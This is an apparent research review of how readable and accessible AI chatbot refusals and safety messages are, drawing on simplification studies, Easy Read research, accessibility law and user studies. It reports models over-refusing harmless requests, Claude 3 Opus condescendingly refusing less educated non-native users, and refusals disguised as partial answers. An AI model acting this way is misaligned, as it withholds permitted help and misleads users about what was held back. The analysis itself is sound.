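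Naming an audience instead of a grade seems to have little effect on the reading level of a model's writing. Färber and colleagues had two models simplify Wikipedia sentences for five kinds of reader. GPT-4o wrote at grade 6.3 for scientists and 6.2 for the general public, and Llama 3.1 wrote at 8.3 and 8.1.

Models adjust their writing more when they are given information about the person asking. In *The Biased Oracle (2025)*, a study of medical explanations, two models wrote simpler text for less educated patients, and Claude's averaged about grade 6.8 for people with a high school education or less. The explanations still tended to be harder than public health guidance recommends. *Compounding Disadvantage (2026)*, an audit of explanations for Indian and American students, found statistically significant differences between student profiles in 209 of 928 comparisons, so these adjustments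 are common but far from universal.

### What models lose when they simplify

Qiu and colleagues tested whether simple replies kept their content by having a second model answer multiple-choice questions using each reply as its reference text. On advice questions, the second model got 80.5 percent right from o4-mini's grade 3 replies and 81.3 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grade 9 replies, so very simple text can keep almost as much useful information as far harder text. But it got only 61.6 percent right from Qwen-2.5-32B's replies, which were written at grade 2.8.

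The researchers also trained small models to write more readably, with mixed results. Training Llama 3.1-8B instead of giving it a simple instruction lowered its score on advice questions from 73 to 65 percent, but the same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 70 to 75 percent. When a model dropped content, it had often shortened a list. For instance, when asked about cholesterol drugs, one trained model named statins and merged the other types into one vague sentence.

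Changes in meaning can be harder to spot than missing facts. The original lung passage in Guidroz and colleagues' trial calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The simplified version calls it "a lung condition that's becoming more common", which is a different claim. One example in *SimplifyMyText* turns a technical error rate into a program "making a mistake only 37.5% of the top time", which uses easy words but doesn't mean anything.

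When a model simplifies a safety message, the most dangerous thing it could drop is an exception. If it shortens "Adults can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours, unless they have liver disease" to "You can take eight tablets a day," the new sentence is easier to read but could seriously harm someone. A company can avoid this risk in fixed messages, such as a crisis panel, by having people write and check the plain version in advance. It can't do this for every live reply, so it would need to check samples for missing conditions as well as reading level.

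### Refusals to less educated and less fluent users

One risk of adjusting to the user is that a model may refuse to answer some people. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question came after a short biography of the supposed user, which varied the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

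Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when the question came with no user biography. The researchers found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in about 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. In another, Claude told the user that the question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village." Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it had.

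The topics Claude refused to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included drugs, anatomy and women's health. A person may urgently need an answer on these subjects, and a mocking refusal could discourage them from asking anyone else.

The result doesn't apply to all models. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused the less educated non-native speakers slightly less often than they refused users with no biography. But all three models gave these users less accurate answers to the questions about misconceptions. AI models also wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge are caricatures. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations may gather similar details.

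Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. The closest recent work, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested 34 models on writing tasks. A model translated real Chinese requests into English of varying quality while keeping the meaning roughly the same. For qualities of the request such as content or spelling, each one-point improvement on a four-point scale went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale. These gains are small, but a weak writer may fall short on several qualities at once. An AI model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's.

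The same study found that models tend to copy the vocabulary and organization of the request. The researchers treat this as a defect because people often use chatbots to improve their writing. It might be an advantage in a safety message, since a user who writes in simple words may also need a simply worded reply. The experiment didn't cover refusals, so it can't show whether less fluent users still get more of them.

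Some evidence suggests that newer models discriminate less when they refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to take on identities that varied by race, gender, religion or disability, then gave them harmless classification tasks. The identity mattered less in more capable models. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2-13B refused 87 percent of the time and Llama 3.2-3B only 0.1 percent. Google's Gemma models, however, refused more in the second generation than in the first. None of the identities concerned education or fluency, and they described the model rather than the user, so the study doesn't overturn the earlier result.

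The language of a request can also affect whether a chatbot refuses it. *IndicSafe (2026)*, a test of safety in South Asian languages, reports that one small Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates on harmless prompts. Someone who switches to their first language to understand a chatbot better could be refused more often, depending on the model.

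### Does plain language patronize good readers?

The experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggests that condescension comes more from how a message treats the reader than from simple wording, which some writers worry will insult people who don't need it. Claude was rude because it commented on people's backgrounds, mimicked their speech and assumed they couldn't follow the answer. The message "Don't take any more. Call 911 now" does none of these things, and a professor would get the same words as someone who left school at 14.

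Evidence on what able readers prefer is indirect. Most participants in Guidroz and colleagues' trial were confident readers, and on average they found the simplified passages easier to work with. Nobody asked whether they felt patronized, and an average could hide a minority who did. The trial also excluded people with a background in the passages' subject, who are probably the most likely to object to simplification.

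In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025), 99 Americans compared fact-checking articles by journalists with AI-written ones of similar length, without knowing which were which. About 62 percent of responses favored the AI articles for clarity, although they scored as harder to read on readability formulas. Participants liked the AI articles' focus, structure and neutral tone. This suggests that readers want clear writing, though not necessarily short words.

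Plain wording can still have drawbacks for experts. A nurse who asks about a drug interaction may want the exact mechanism, and a simplified answer could waste her time or leave out a detail she needs. That is a good reason to let users ask for technical answers, but a much weaker reason to make urgent warnings harder to read, because reading "Call 911 now" takes her only a second or two and she can ask for the details in her next message.

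## Cognitive disabilities, Easy Read and accessibility rules

Plain wording helps many people, but a cognitive disability can make a message hard to use even when the words are easy. For example, someone may understand an instruction to call someone but forget it before reaching the phone. Different disabilities also cause trouble at different points in the same message.

### What each condition makes hard

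For each of six conditions, the table lists the part of the chatbot's first reply to Rosa that would probably give a reader with that condition the most trouble. The last column is inference from what each condition usually affects. No study appears to have tested refusals or crisis messages with any of these groups.

| Condition | What it often makes hard | Likely trouble in the reply to Rosa |
|---|---|---|
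| Intellectual disability | Vocabulary; working out what a text leaves unsaid | "Exceeded"; the unstated conclusion that she may have poisoned herself |
| Aphasia (loss of language after a brain injury such as a stroke) | Finding words; following long sentences | The 32-word sentence about nausea; having to explain the problem on the phone |
| Dementia | Retaining new information | Three places to contact, with nothing to show which one to remember |
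| Dyslexia | Decoding written words | "Individualized assessment" |
| ADHD | Sustaining attention | The phone number, which comes last |
| Autism | Indirect or figurative wording | A danger that the reply only hints at |

Autistic readers may have more trouble with a soft refusal than with Rosa's hard one, because the soft one requires them to infer that the model is declining. Crisis messages also often use figures of speech, such as "reach out".

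People with the same diagnosis vary widely, and many autistic people read very well. A change that helps one group may hinder another. Someone with dementia may need an instruction repeated, but repetition gives a reader with ADHD more text to get through. A person with aphasia may understand "Call 911" and still be unable to say what is wrong when someone answers, so being able to text for help could matter more than simpler words.

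Most research on adapted text concerns intellectual disability. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 to 90 percent of people with intellectual disabilities have difficulty understanding and expressing language, and that up to 95 percent have reduced literacy.

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) compared the reading comprehension of 18 Austrian adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 adults without, mostly current or former students. They read 12 short German texts on a tablet, each in its original form, simplified by experts, or simplified by software. The group with disabilities answered 47.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the other group answered 92.8 percent correctly. The text stayed on the screen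 with the questions, so forgetting can't explain most of the difference.

The experts' versions clearly helped the students, but the benefit for readers with disabilities was smaller and less certain. Some of those readers moved on to the questions at speeds equivalent to thousands of words per minute, so they had barely read the text. A chatbot user who scrolls past a crisis message may likewise not have read it. The students could typically repeat seven digits in order, but the readers with disabilities could typically repeat four or five, which is enough for 988 but not for a ten-digit helpline number.

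Dyslexia seems to cause less trouble when the words are familiar. In *The Role of Emoticons in the Comprehension of Emotional and Non-emotional Messages* (Leśniak and Grzybowski, 2021), 32 Polish pupils aged 11 to 15, half with dyslexia, read chat messages of three to six sentences that disappeared after 20 seconds. Pupils with dyslexia took about six seconds to answer each question, compared with four for the others, but were clearly less accurate on only one of the four types of message.

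Small pictures of the people and things mentioned may have helped. On messages without emotional content, pupils with dyslexia scored 24.8 out of 28 with pictures and 22.9 without, and the other pupils also scored higher with pictures. But the two sets of messages were different, so the ones with pictures may have been easier to begin with. None of the messages contained difficult words, so the study can't show how these pupils would cope with phrases such as "individualized assessment".

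### How writers produce Easy Read

Easy Read grew out of the People First movement for disability rights in the 1970s, according to the research survey *Easy-to-Read*. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) lists simplified language, short lines, large type, pictures, and explanations of difficult terms among the usual features of Easy Read texts.

Easy Read, unlike plain language, is specifically for people with cognitive or learning disabilities. It is stricter about wording and layout, and it gives readers a larger part in checking the text. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (2026) notes that the Spanish standard for Easy Read emphasizes evaluation by people with intellectual disabilities.

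In *EASIER corpus*, which describes a collection of simplified Spanish words, a facilitator projected sentences on a screen, read each one aloud, and asked a group of people with intellectual disabilities whether they knew the difficult word and what it meant. One three-hour session covered 25 words, so this kind of checking is practical only for fixed messages.

An Easy Read message for Rosa might look like this, with a picture of a phone beside the fourth line:

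You may have taken too many painkillers.
This can make you very ill.
Stop taking painkillers.
Call 911 now.
911 is the number for an ambulance.

This invented version says "Stop taking painkillers" because Easy Read guidelines advise against negative wording such as "Don't take any more". Refusals are hard to write without negatives, and some are riskier than others. For example, the shorter reply in the first section begins, "I can't tell you that more is safe", and a reader who catches only the last three words would think that taking more is safe.

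Text labelled Easy Read can still be hard to read. Wilson and colleagues describe two analyses in which the average Easy Read health document suited a reader aged 13 or 14, although research suggests aiming for a reading age of 8. Only 13 of the 29 studies they reviewed mentioned people with intellectual disabilities helping to write or check the material.

### Does Easy Read work?

Buell and colleagues separated the effect of simpler wording from the effect of help from another person in *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (2019). Sixty British adults with intellectual disabilities read a text of about 280 words on food and health. Half read a simple version, at Flesch-Kincaid grade 4, and half read a complex one, at grade 14. The two versions had the same layout and nearly the same pictures.

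Half the readers of each version also had a helper, who followed a script. The helper summarized the topic, explained each point, gave an example of a question someone might ask, and drew a conclusion from the text. Everyone then answered eight spoken questions. The average scores, out of 28, were:

| | With a helper | Without a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| Complex text | 12.9 | 14.7 |

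Neither simpler wording nor a helper made a statistically significant difference overall. Readers of the simple text scored 1.7 points higher on average, but the true effect could plausibly be from 1 point lower to 4.3 points higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, among people with a helper, those who had the simple text did clearly better than those who had the complex text. Buell and colleagues suggest that when a text is already too hard, an explanation becomes one more thing to process.

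Readers' own vocabulary mattered far more, accounting for 47 percent of the variation in scores. Their average reading age was about seven, so even the simple text was too hard for many of them. Twelve other volunteers could not take part because they read below beginner level. The trial is therefore a poor test of how much very simple wording can help. The researchers also modeled the complex text on the hardest documents that England's Department of Health had published as Easy Read, rather than on an ordinary leaflet.

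*Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016) reviewed 42 papers and found limited support for Easy Read in health care. Ten years later, Wilson and colleagues still found no study showing that Easy Read itself produced a significant gain in knowledge or a change in behavior. The typical study in their review included only seven people with intellectual disabilities.

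The four comprehension experiments in the review, including the trial by Buell and colleagues, had conflicting results. In a randomized study from 2018, participants made gains in knowledge that lasted six months, but supporters helped them throughout, which may explain the gains. In another experiment, people generally understood more when someone explained the text to them, but in 17 percent of cases the explanation lowered their scores. Many people with intellectual disabilities said they valued Easy Read and having someone to go through it with, while others said it belonged "in the bin".

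Evidence on individual features is also mixed. Buell and colleagues cite research in which familiar linking words such as "because" and "so" helped readers with intellectual disabilities make inferences, while using more common words made no significant difference. In another study, texts that repeated the same nouns and verbs were understood less well, even though official British guidance recommended repetition. Cutting a text into very short sentences can remove linking words, so "Stop taking painkillers because you may have taken too many" might work better than the same information on separate lines, though no one seems to have tested this.

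Most of these studies used leaflets several pages long. Easy Read could work better for a safety message of 20 or 30 words, which demands much less memory, but that is a guess. The closest evidence on distressed readers comes from *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*. Staff in psychiatric wards used Easy Read to tell patients about routines and what to expect, and their impression was that patients were less distressed and more compliant. However, patients can comply without understanding what they read.

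### Voice assistants and chatbots

*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) is an unusually detailed case study of one woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. She had given up on a tablet because the menus and icons frustrated her, but she kept using Alexa, mostly to play music. The share of commands she had to repeat fell from about 20 percent to less than 10.

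Some commands kept failing because they required words she didn't use. She could say the Italian for "enough" instead of "stop", but she had no substitute for "notification". A crisis panel could create the same problem with a button labeled "Access resources".

As she grew more confident, she began asking follow-up questions, such as why a certain program wasn't listed after she had asked what was on television that evening. Alexa often lost the context and gave a generic reply such as "I don't understand", which frustrated her. Under Tang and colleagues' broad definition, this reply could count as a refusal. The user can't tell from it what went wrong or what to try next. Current chatbots keep track of a conversation much better, but a stock refusal has the same fault.

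Alexa's reminders worked much better. They addressed her by name and prompted her to do something at that moment, such as take her medicine or put on her glasses before going out. She followed 1,280 of 1,350 reminders, including all 270 about medicine. Earlier, when a caregiver reminded her, she took her medicine only about half the time, though that figure is an estimate. She is only one person and had months to get used to the voice, but her results suggest that a short prompt for immediate action can work well for someone who struggles with menus and unfamiliar words.

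Autistic people also turn to chatbots when stressed. One user quoted in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic." When a user discloses both their condition and their state of mind like this, a chatbot could adjust its reply.

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, collected 576 replies from a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received either no information about the user, a user profile, or a user profile with instructions on how to adapt. Each profile described someone with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both ADHD and autism. The instructions were to use headings and small steps, and not to advise users to hide their traits.

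With the full instructions, replies grew 22 percent longer and gained about two headings each. Hedging words such as "might" and "could" fell from around two per reply to less than 0.5. Gupta and Buryi describe the adapted replies as clearer and more supportive, but no disabled people read them. Longer replies could be worse for people who struggle to sustain attention. Some hedges also carry information that a safety message needs. In Rosa's case, "You may have taken a dangerous amount" is true, but removing "may" could make it false.

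The profile alone barely changed how much the models encouraged users to act "normal". Scores for this fell by 36 to 44 percent only when the instructions forbade it, so a company can't rely on a model to work out what a user with a disability needs. The study doesn't show whether mentioning a disability makes a refusal more likely, because the two models used to judge refusals didn't agree reliably.

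### Can models write Easy Read?

Models can produce text that scores well as Easy Read on automatic measures, but those measures leave out much of what distinguishes Easy Read. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego, 2025) used a small Google model to rewrite Spanish local news in both plain language and Easy Read. The system came second in a competition for Easy Read. Its plain versions averaged 91.7 on a Spanish readability formula, and its Easy Read versions averaged 91.6. The formula doesn't measure layout or line breaks, so it couldn't distinguish the two formats.

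Earlier attempts with a different model changed "2000 people" to "many people" and got some dates wrong. Such errors would matter much more in a warning about tablets than in local news.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) worked on personalizing German simplifications for people with intellectual disabilities. Direct preference optimization trains a model on choices between two versions of a text. Readers can make these choices themselves, but they may not prefer the version they understand best. In the Austrian study, readers with intellectual disabilities rated the software's versions as slightly easier than the originals, but their answers showed no clear improvement. That software is now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

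### What accessibility rules require

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) for people who make websites and web applications. The document recommends using literal language, separating each instruction and avoiding double negatives, and a chatbot company could apply all of this to refusals. But W3C describes it as informative and not a standard, so companies don't have to follow it.

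Many countries' laws use W3C's standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), as a benchmark. WCAG has three levels of conformance, A, AA and AAA, and the laws usually require AA. The criterion on reading level belongs to AAA, the strictest level. It applies to text that requires more than a lower secondary education, or about nine years of school, to read. For such text, the website must offer a simpler version or supplementary material, such as pictures or a spoken version, but it doesn't have to simplify the original.

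WCAG covers web content whether a person or a program wrote it, so it applies to a refusal on a web page. Message A, the stiff crisis message that scored at grade 11.7 in the section on readability formulas, would probably need a simpler alternative under WCAG's reading-level criterion. That criterion is Level AAA, so a company that aims only for AA doesn't have to provide the alternative. W3C advises against requiring AAA for entire websites because some content can't meet every AAA criterion.

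Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to disclose certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. This information must be clear and meet "applicable accessibility requirements". The article is binding, but its accessibility clause covers notices such as "You are chatting with an AI", not refusals, caveats or crisis messages. It also sets no reading level of its own and leaves the details to other laws.

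One of those laws, the European Accessibility Act, does require information about consumer banking services to be no harder than B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale for language learners. This limit could plausibly cover a bank chatbot's refusal to discuss an account. But in the Austrian study, readers with intellectual disabilities found even the experts' simplified texts hard, and those were at A2, two levels below B2.

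In England, the Accessible Information Standard requires public health and social care services to give disabled people information they can understand. Services often use Easy Read to meet this duty. If a hospital gave its patients a chatbot, the duty would presumably apply to the chatbot's refusals and warnings. It would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a patient used at home. The section on crisis messages covers laws on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users.

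## How people interpret refusals

Readers of a refusal need to know that the model has declined, exactly what it has declined, whether they did anything wrong, and what to do next. A refusal in simple words can still leave these things unclear. Suppose the chatbot had told Rosa only "Sorry, I can't help with that." She had mentioned an overdose, nausea, another tablet and not being able to go on, and "that" could refer to any of them. She might conclude that the chatbot doesn't discuss medicines, or that it won't talk to anyone in her state, and she still wouldn't know whom to call.

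Researchers have mostly asked how people feel about refusals, and hardly ever what people take them to mean.

### Five ways to respond to a risky request

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five forms of reply to questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The table's examples are invented replies to Rosa's question about taking more painkillers.

| Form of reply | What the reply does | Example |
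|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and stops | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't answer that, because I don't know how much you've taken." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't advise on doses, but I can suggest other ways to ease a toothache." |
| Partial compliance | Answers vaguely, without saying that anything is missing | "The right amount depends on many things, including the strength of the tablets." |
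| Full compliance | Answers the question | "No. Don't take any more." |

Redirection, as the study defines it, involves openly declining, so it is a hard refusal, while partial compliance is a soft one. Rosa's question has a safe full answer, so the chatbot didn't need to refuse it.

The study had 480 participants in the United States. Each of them read eight questions with replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. The questions looked harmless, such as how vaccines work or how to make fire without matches. Participants also read a motive and imagined that it was theirs. The person asking about fire, for example, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. Everyone saw four full answers and one example of each kind of refusal, and rated every reply on seven-point scales. The average ratings were:

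| Form of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |

People liked partial answers far more than any open refusal. Whether they imagined having a harmful or harmless motive made little difference to their ratings overall, but those who imagined a harmful one reacted more negatively to refusals. An explanation made a refusal seem much more transparent but only somewhat more satisfying. Offering something related raised satisfaction about as much as an explanation did.

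### The trouble with hidden refusals

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users safe and satisfied. This may work for the questions they chose, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", where a general answer is nearly complete. But Rosa needs a yes or a no. If she reads that the right amount depends on the strength of the tablets, she may check the packet, decide hers are weak and take two more.

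The transparency ratings are a reason to worry about partial answers. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to leave out any sign that it was refusing, and they write that such replies create "an illusion of compliance". Participants still rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. The most likely explanation is that many people didn't notice that the model was holding something back, although some may have understood "transparent" differently.

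The study's closest test of comprehension was a rating of how far the chatbot had complied with the request. Partial answers scored 1.34 points below full ones, compared with 3.13 for redirections, 3.39 for explained refusals and 4.18 for direct refusals. So people noticed that partial answers were less complete. But an average rating can't show how many of them realized that the chatbot had withheld something on purpose, or whether they knew what it was. This matters because a user who mistakes a soft refusal for an answer has no reason to ask someone else.

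The study also didn't test an obvious alternative, a partial answer in which the chatbot openly says what it is leaving out. For example, a chatbot could explain in general how vaccines work and then say which part of the question it won't answer. Such a reply might keep most of the satisfaction without misleading anyone.

Zheng and colleagues also tested reward models, which score a model's replies during training. These often ranked partial answers last, and the nine chatbots in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom gave them. The researchers regard this as a failure to train models on what users want. Low scores seem reasonable, though, for a vague reply presented as an answer.

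### How wording assigns blame

People who refuse a request usually give a reason, and the reason implies who is responsible for the refusal. "I don't know how" points to the speaker, "my boss won't let me" to someone else, and "that would be wrong" to the person who asked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* applies this idea from linguistics to chatbots. The study tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The models refused 77 percent of the time. The examples for Rosa are again invented.

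| Reason given | Who seems responsible | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unclear | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The model is unable to do it | The model | 1% | "I can't work out a safe dose, because I don't know what you've taken." |
| The rules forbid it | The company | 6% | "My guidelines don't let me give doses." |
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | The user | 70% | "I can't help you misuse medicine." |

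Claude Opus 4.6's refusals included a reason of the last kind 92 percent of the time, while 92 percent of refusals from GPT-4o, a much older model, included no reason.

The 70 percent figure probably overstates how often users would feel blamed. "I can't help with this, because another tablet could kill you" belongs in the last category because it mentions harm, but few people would take it as an accusation. The requests also came from collections used to test whether models refuse, and some asked for help with violent crime. Models refused only 47 percent of requests for specialized advice, the kind most like Rosa's question.

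The paper separately measures whether a reply presents the request or the user's intention as wrong. Around 40 percent of refusals about suicide and self-harm did so, the lowest rate for any group of topics. These refusals also expressed the most sympathy. The measure counts replies that call a request harmful, so some of the 40 percent may have sounded worried rather than disapproving. Even so, the paper contrasts the figure with British clinical guidance that staff should be nonjudgmental toward people who self-harm, because many already feel ashamed.

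Expressions of concern can also sound like accusations. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. The researchers counted this as sympathy but argue that it treats the user as mentally ill. A novelist researching a plot might well be offended.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4 percent or fewer. Omitting "sorry" makes a refusal slightly shorter without removing practical information, though it may make the refusal feel colder.

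Refusals often include a next step. About 55 percent included an offer to help with something else, and 39 percent included other useful information. But an offer to discuss another topic doesn't help users find out where to take their original problem.

This research describes what models write but didn't test how users react to it. Other work only partly fills the gap. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users strongly preferred ordinary answers to refusals on ethical grounds. That comparison can't show whether users disliked being blamed or simply disliked getting no answer.

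### When explanations help

Nahar and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether explanations still help when refusals are repeated. They showed 599 American adults 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, each with a prepared AI reply. Some replies were correct and others were false. Each group also saw zero, two or four refusals. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also read that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

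| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without an explanation (out of 5) | Satisfaction with an explanation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the highest of these scores is low, and people who saw two explained refusals were slightly less satisfied overall with their 18 replies than people who saw none.

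The repeated wording may be the real cause, rather than the frequency of refusals. People who saw two refusals read each explanation once, while people who saw four read each one twice. The second group may have tired of the stock phrases, much as people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. A chatbot that explained each refusal in fresh, specific words might do better.

The refusals in the experiment were for lack of knowledge, not for safety. "I found conflicting information" isn't about the user, whereas a safety reason implies that the model could answer but won't, and it may suggest that the user is dangerous or in danger. Giving a safety reason might help more than the explanations tested, help less, or make matters worse.

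The experiment also gives a strong reason not to judge safety messages by satisfaction. Participants recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Telling Rosa that two more tablets are fine would therefore score higher than telling her that the chatbot doesn't know. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences may learn to guess. Training on the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected could similarly teach a model to hide its refusals.

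Some people mind refusals more than others. Participants with a strong general need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points better overall, on a five-point scale, than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Frightened users may want certainty just as badly, but this is only a guess because the researchers measured a lasting personality trait.

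### Refusals during emotional support

The people in these experiments had little at stake. Tang and colleagues instead studied people who used chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed the 32 users mentioned in the first section and 21 professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. Ten of the 16 people they interviewed were professionals.

In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their effects from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), so they seem to have expected most of the harm to come soon after the refusal. The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly report bad experiences, so the ratings might have been higher for more typical refusals.

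Users in the interviews found hard refusals easy to recognize but painful. One woman said that she "felt shame" when the chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something, and that many users feel blamed. Another user thought hard refusals sounded "corporate". One professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

The same woman, the disabled user mentioned in the first section, had a different problem with soft refusals. She said that standard phrases appeared inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She called this "camouflaged" and said it made it harder to work out what was going on. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had come to prefer hard ones because "they're easy to identify." With hard refusals, she could also tell that something she had said had triggered the system.

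This is one person's opinion, but it deserves more weight than another satisfaction score because it concerns what she could understand. It also suggests that the ratings in Zheng and colleagues' study might change with experience, since their participants each saw one partial answer, while she had seen enough soft refusals to recognize the pattern.

Users also resented refusals that misread them. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, and he felt less safe about what he had told it. He would have preferred the chatbot to say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right. This is a good suggestion for an ordinary conversation, but in an emergency the chatbot would have to tell the user what to do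 before asking.

He also objected to the advice itself. "I know I can see a doctor," he said, calling the reply infantilizing. The disabled woman had similar complaints about suggestions to take a walk outside, which ignored her abilities and could add to her distress. Most of the professionals still favored referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's own support was too unpredictable in a crisis. One acknowledged that giving someone only a crisis number might feel like "the AI is hanging up on them."

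The two groups disagree less than it seems. The users mostly objected to advice they already knew or couldn't follow, and a referral can avoid that by naming a specific service and explaining what it can do. For example, an adult already knows to see a doctor, but may not know that a pharmacist can check the problem today without an appointment.

People also reacted to refusals differently. One man was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another user switched to Gemini. A refusal can therefore lead someone to another chatbot, which may be either more or less cautious than the first.

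### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' rules, notes that OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, include examples of both compliant and non-compliant replies. In the first version, from 2024, the ideal reply to someone who wanted tips for getting away with shoplifting was simply "I can't help with that." The October 2025 version still accepts such a reply to the pathogen request described in the first section, but not to the user who wants employees' contact details. Offering that user another way to make contact fits with OpenAI's general principles, which include users' freedom and autonomy.

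Anthropic's rules put more emphasis on openness. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage on declining. Under that passage, Claude needn't give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If it helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear and not pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. Partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, which is the form of refusal users liked best, would break this rule.

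In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They warn that a model trained to answer every emotional conversation with generic advice to seek professional help might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The man with the drink made a similar complaint.

Anthropic's insistence on openness is valuable for a user like Rosa, but a refusal can be open about declining and still be too hard to read, as the chatbot's first reply to her was. The freedom to leave out reasons also has a drawback, because a reader who gets no reason may imagine a worse one, such as "I've done something wrong." OpenAI's examples are useful because they show how to judge a refusal by whether it gives the user a next step. The pathogen case is a reasonable exception to that standard.

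Users may also be unable to tell whose rule is stopping them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model may receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, an app's developer and the user, and has to decide which apply. If a shop's chatbot refuses to discuss medicines, the shop may have restricted it, and a general-purpose chatbot might answer the same question. A user could work this out from "I can only help with orders in this app", but not from "I can't help with that".

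### Warmth and clarity

The argument for warmth is that people who feel ashamed or abandoned after a refusal may stop asking for help, and the interviews give some reason to expect this. Clarity also matters because people need to know they have been refused before they can look for help elsewhere. It matters even more for readers who miss hints, including some autistic people, and for those who read quickly and inaccurately.

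Most ways of making a refusal warmer don't make it less clear. A model can state what it is declining and why, treat the question as reasonable, avoid blame and suggest a next step. For example, if someone asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant, the model could reply, "I can't tell you whether to stop, because I don't know your history. It's a sensible question to ask. Please don't stop suddenly. Your pharmacist can talk it through with you today."

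Warmth and clarity conflict when the warmth depends on hiding something. Partial compliance is the clearest example, but a kind excuse can also mislead. The woman who preferred hard refusals also liked it when Replika, a companion app, replied, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." She found this more positive because it put the blame on the app rather than the user. But if the company has forbidden the topic, the message is untrue and may encourage the user to try again later. An honest message, such as "I'm not allowed to talk about this here. You haven't done anything wrong," would be almost as gentle.

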